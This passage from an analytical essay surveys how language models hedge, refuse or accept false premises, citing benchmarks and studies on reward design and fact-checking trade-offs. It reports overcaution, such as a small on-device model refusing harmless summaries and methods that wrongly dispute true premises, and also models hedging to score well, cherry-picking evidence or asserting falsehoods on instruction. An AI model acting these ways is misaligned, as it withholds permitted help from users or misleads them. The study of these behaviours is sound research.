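The model trained only on demonstrations was more evasive than InstructGPT with every prompt. If OpenAI was right that the rankings introduced over-hedging, InstructGPT would probably have been the more evasive model.

However, this measure is poor at detecting InstructGPT's kind of hedging. The scores come from versions of GPT-3 trained to predict human judgments, and Evans and colleagues found early signs that these judge models overestimated both the truthfulness and the informativeness of InstructGPT's answers. InstructGPT's long replies usually mentioned something concrete, even if they didn't assert it, so the judge models could score them as informative. Hedges also tended to accompany true answers in the judge models' training data, so hedging itself could raise the truthfulness score. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic metrics overstated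 the gains of their models trained with reinforcement learning.

Human judges can be stricter than the automatic judge. Under the rule Evans and colleagues used, an answer that says a question is difficult because of various factors is false if those factors don't explain the difficulty. The pumpkin reply would probably fail, since no plausible type of pumpkin would survive a fast cannonball. The automatic judge could well have rated it both true and informative.

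The table is therefore better evidence about outright refusals to answer than about long hedges. Training on rankings appears to have made such refusals less common, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings on stated doubt. Long hedges could still have become more common without affecting these figures.

### Making hedging less rewarding

A model can also learn to hedge even if no rater likes hedging. A reward that penalizes mistakes favours vague statements because they are seldom wrong. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, an AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the model's description with a reference description and checks the differences against the image. To discourage vagueness, the judge counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite statement.

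The method also lowers the reward when a description contains too many phrases such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B":

final reward = reward × e^(−c × excess phrases)

The number c sets how severe the penalty is. Only phrases beyond an allowance based on the description's length count as excess, so the model can still express some real uncertainty.

The experiments show that a model can easily avoid mistakes by committing to less. When the judge instead gave each description a single overall score, training quickly reduced false claims, but the descriptions became much shorter and omitted more facts. The *ClaimDiff-RL* rewards balanced errors and omissions better. These comparisons test the whole design, so they don't show how much the penalty for hedging contributed. The method also needs an image to check claims against, whereas a judge of the pumpkin reply would have to know what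 a cannonball does to a pumpkin.

For text, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried something closer to the adversarial data collection that OpenAI had proposed. They took pairs of answers from existing preference data and made the rejected answer vaguer, keeping the original choice as the winner. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people about vague answers by 22.8 percentage points and hardly changed the models' scores on a general benchmark. This supports OpenAI's expectation that targeted data could reduce hedging, provided the vague answer is clearly labeled as worse.

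Such corrections can go too far. The same method made reward models too reluctant to favour flattering answers or answers formatted as lists, so they disagreed with people slightly more about both. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, which developers had trained not to favour long answers, became worse at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. A reward model trained to mark down every hedge could likewise discourage a chat model from expressing doubt when it has good reason to.

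Overconfidence may harm users' decisions for longer than excessive hedging does. In a longer version of the Marvin experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people to play 50 rounds and told them after each one whether they had decided well. In the first 20 rounds, Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers for one group and doubtful about five correct answers for another. In the remaining 30 rounds, its confidence always matched its accuracy. The group that saw unwarranted doubt made good decisions 66% of the time at first but recovered to 98%. The group that saw unwarranted certainty started at 76% and reached only 86%.

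## Whether later models challenge false premises, and at what cost

OpenAI expected that training on deliberately difficult prompts would greatly reduce both of InstructGPT's faults. Some newer models reject most nonsensical questions, so training can evidently make a model much less likely to accept false premises. Models do less well when the false premise is an ordinary mistake. Methods that make a model challenge more false premises also tend to make it dispute true ones, which is a drawback because most questions contain no false premise.

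### Nonsense questions

BullshitBench v2, which Peter Gostev released in 2026, consists of 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical vocabulary but make no sense. One concerns a board resolution's "fiduciary intensity", which is not a legal concept. Three AI judges grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition of the problem, or acceptance of the nonsense.

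Arena, a company that runs public comparisons of AI models, reported clear pushback rates from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. Anthropic's models improved most, from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's models rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies have released newer models since.

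Larger models tended to do better, but size explains only part of the variation in scores. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, reached 78%, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, reached 13%. Arena concluded that developers can train this ability and that scale alone doesn't produce it. That inference is reasonable, but the scores can't show which part of the training was responsible. Adversarial prompts of the kind OpenAI proposed might have contributed, as might a change in what raters reward.

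Anthropic has disclosed that the developers of Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax trained on large numbers of exchanges with Claude. In *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis' unsigned reanalysis of 8,000 answers, models from those developers averaged 0.65 for pushback on a scale from 0 to 2, no better than models with no known link to Claude (0.66) and far below Claude (1.35). Training on Claude's answers evidently didn't pass on its habit of pushing back. Few of those exchanges may have contained a nonsense question, in which case the result would fit OpenAI's suspicion that models need to see such prompts in training.

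Ashita Orbis' main objection is that the benchmark doesn't distinguish noticing nonsense from refusing to engage with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave that answer zero, the same grade as for failing to notice the problem at all. About 6% of the 3,242 failed answers contained phrases such as "not a real concept".

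This objection affects the meaning of the scores more than the ranking. If those answers counted as partial recognition, OpenAI's average would rise from 0.77 to 0.78 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36. A phrase search will miss subtler signs of recognition, so the true share of such answers could be higher. But a user who receives a scoring system for a meaningless quantity is still badly served, and Ashita Orbis accepts that grading the effect on the user is defensible.

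The two accounts also differ on reasoning before answering. Arena found that more reasoning didn't reliably help and that it lowered the scores of several model families. It suggested that because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, the models put the extra effort into constructing an answer. Ashita Orbis attributed part of the decline to length. The judges consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, and reasoning made the answers of models other than Claude about 155 characters longer on average. However, the correlation between the changes in length and score was only −0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation.

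One of Ashita Orbis' own examples supports Arena's reading. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro's reply included "There is zero attributable elasticity". With reasoning, its reply called the same question magnificent and worked out an answer from several theories, which is worse for the user regardless of length.

A more serious weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. One version of GPT-3 came close to doing this on FalseQA. Ruling it out for Claude would require pairing each nonsense question with a sensible one that uses the same vocabulary.

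Anthropic also runs its own false-premise test, in which a leading model still failed to be honest in a fifth of cases. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 80.0% on false premises, against 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These figures can't be compared with those in earlier system cards because Anthropic had made the test harder.

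Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no false-premise test in its honesty section. It reports that the new model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers. The model also more often follows developers' instructions to assert something it can recognize as false, if it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. Neither result concerns false premises in users' questions, but they are a reason not to assume that each new model will be better at objecting than the last.

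### Ordinary false claims

Nonsense questions give a model an unusual cue, because their words don't fit together. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* instead used about 13,000 claims that someone might actually believe, from health, science and Wikipedia. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi put each claim into five prompts, each taking it for granted more strongly than the last. For a claim such as "garlic cures colds", the first prompt would be a neutral question about whether it does. The second question would mention a tentative belief in the claim, and the third would assume that supporting evidence exists. The fourth prompt would request an article supporting the claim, and the fifth would demand one with citations.

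An AI judge labeled each answer as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or staying neutral. Its labels matched those of human annotators with an F1 of 0.93. The table shows how often models rejected false claims and accepted true ones, as a percentage of answers, averaged over the five strengths. "Less" means no reasoning, or the lowest reasoning setting for GPT-5 Mini.

| Model | False claims rejected: less reasoning | More reasoning | True claims accepted: less reasoning | More reasoning |
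|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1 | 58.1 | 64.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7 | 67.2 | 76.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 73.7 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged. The two Qwen models caught more false claims partly by wrongly challenging more true ones. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate on both, so a model can learn to reject more false claims without also rejecting more true ones.

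The range of 26% to 42% includes neutral prompts, which take nothing for granted, and counts a neutral answer to a false claim as a failure, so it is not a pure failure rate for false-premise questions. At the strongest level, where the user demanded an article supporting the claim, models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged. Some of those failures are models writing one-sided prose on request. The researchers ran these tests in December 2025 on models that are now at least a generation old, several of which were small when they came out.

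Reasoning made the models take sides more often, even on claims with mixed evidence, where a neutral answer was correct. On those claims, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 25.7% to 7.9% with reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 18.5% to 5.0%. InstructGPT over-hedged simple questions, but these models hedged too little on claims with mixed evidence.

The researchers read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In most of those cases, it then made small errors as it gathered supporting evidence and built on those errors. In 43% of the failures, the model's reasoning chose favourable facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented them. A model can only leave out contrary evidence it has, so these cases support the explanation that models have relevant knowledge but fail to use it.

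*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, including questions with false premises. Two models with extra reasoning training abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it.

Both of InstructGPT's faults can still occur in one widely used model. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small model that Apple builds into its devices and opens to outside developers. It gave confident answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. It also refused to summarize 18% of 310 harmless texts, such as emails and news articles, and Apple's more permissive setting made no difference. These refusals show the same kind of misplaced caution as InstructGPT's hedged pumpkin reply, in a cruder form.

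Pandey and colleagues included the controls that BullshitBench lacks. Apple's model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so its caution about summaries didn't extend to ordinary questions. Three other models of similar size gave confident answers to between 7% and 26% of the false-premise questions, so small models don't inevitably have this fault. The comparison may make those three look better than they are, though, because the study counted only answers to which the model assigned a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and Apple's model reported about 99 almost every time.

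### The cost to true premises

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) measured how efforts to make a model catch more false premises affect its answers to ordinary questions. They compared plain question answering with most of the remedies other researchers had proposed. For some, they prompted the model to look for false premises before answering. For others, they split the question into its premises and checked each one, or used software to search for a better prompt. They also switched off the attention heads that Yuan and colleagues had identified, and trained one model on false-premise questions as Hu and colleagues had done.

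They ran these methods on four sets of questions. Two came from real users, one from a search engine and the other (CREPE) from Reddit. The third, Syn-QA², contains questions generated from a database of facts, with names swapped to make some premises false. The fourth, Cancer-Myth, contains questions about cancer that a language model wrote and experts checked. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and several small open ones. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers from 1 to 5. An answer earned a 5 if it clearly identified and explained a false premise, or if the premise was true and it made no attempt to correct anything.

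In almost every setting, methods that did better on false-premise questions did worse on true-premise ones. With plain answering, the model rarely rejected a false premise but scored best on true-premise questions. When first asked to identify any false premise, it scored among the best on false-premise questions and among the worst on true-premise ones.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to fact-checking. They gave models the correct list of premises, so the models only had to judge whether each was true. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93% of false premises when it relied on its own knowledge, but it accepted only 33% of the true ones. A model specialized in medicine did about the same. The models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm, which scores well on a test made up mostly of false premises.

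More evidence helped only a little. With web search, Gemini accepted 76% of true premises on Syn-QA² but 31% on Cancer-Myth. On this narrower task, extra reasoning mostly made the model object more often. It lowered acceptance of true premises in every setting, including a drop from 31% to 21% on Cancer-Myth with web search.

The small open models might have done better with web search, but Wang and colleagues gave them only passages from a fixed set of pages. They also tested none of the largest models and tried training with only one small model. Their results are better evidence about adding a checking step to an existing model than about what a developer could achieve by training a new one.

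### Weighing the two errors

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions have false premises. To estimate this, Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chat models, and judged that about 13 contained one. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 8% and 21%. They then weighted each method's two scores accordingly:

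overall score = 0.13 × (false-premise score) + 0.87 × (true-premise score)

Plain answering scored best by this measure, and the weighting made any other result unlikely. False-premise questions count for only 0.13 of the overall score, so a method that raised a model from the worst possible score on them to the best, a gain of 4 points, would add 0.52 overall. Losing 0.6 points on true-premise questions, which count for the other 0.87, would cancel that gain. If every wrong challenge lowers an answer's score by the full 4 points, a model would lose 0.6 points by wrongly challenging about 15% of sound questions.

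The formula treats accepting a false premise and wrongly challenging a true one as equally bad. If accepting a false premise does h times as much harm, the first term is multiplied by h. At h = 5, the same 4-point gain would justify a loss of about 3 points.

The next table applies this to results from several studies. It assumes 100 questions, 13 of them with a false premise, and a model that would otherwise have accepted every premise. The last column gives the value of h above which the method does more good than harm. The tests differed in difficulty, so the rows show rough magnitudes, not a ranking.

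| Method | False premises caught | Sound questions wrongly challenged | Worthwhile if h exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash checking facts with web search, Syn-QA² (Wang and colleagues) | 12 | 21 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash checking facts from memory, Cancer-Myth (Wang and colleagues) | 12 | 58 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B told to check every premise (Wagner) | 10 | 50 | 5.2 |
| The same, only where a probe signalled doubt (Wagner) | 5 | 12 | 2.2 |
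| MACAW trained on FalseQA and ordinary questions (Hu and colleagues) | 11 | 1 | 0.1 |

Training on examples does far better here than adding a checking step, which supports the remedy OpenAI proposed. But FalseQA's premises were absurd, and its ordinary questions looked very different from those with false premises. If the 87 sound questions had resembled FalseQA's matched pairs, MACAW would have wrongly challenged about 10 of them, and the last figure would be 0.9. The table has no result for a model trained on examples and tested on premises as subtle as those in Cancer-Myth.

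For questions about cancer, h might well be above 1. If someone wrongly believes that their cancer is untreatable and asks how to prepare for life without treatment, an answer that accepts the premise could lead them to miss the chance of treatment. Wang and colleagues also expect false premises to be more common in medicine, where people know less about what they are asking. If 30% of patients' questions contained one, the Cancer-Myth fact-checker would be worthwhile once h exceeded 1.7, down from 4.8.

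Wrong challenges do harm in medicine too. If a model contradicts a patient who has correctly described a drug's side effects, the patient may ignore a real warning sign or stop trusting accurate advice. The model could soften its objections by answering the question and suggesting that the patient check a premise with a doctor. But if a fact-checker flags two-thirds of true premises as doubtful, the model would add this caution to most sound questions and over-hedge again.
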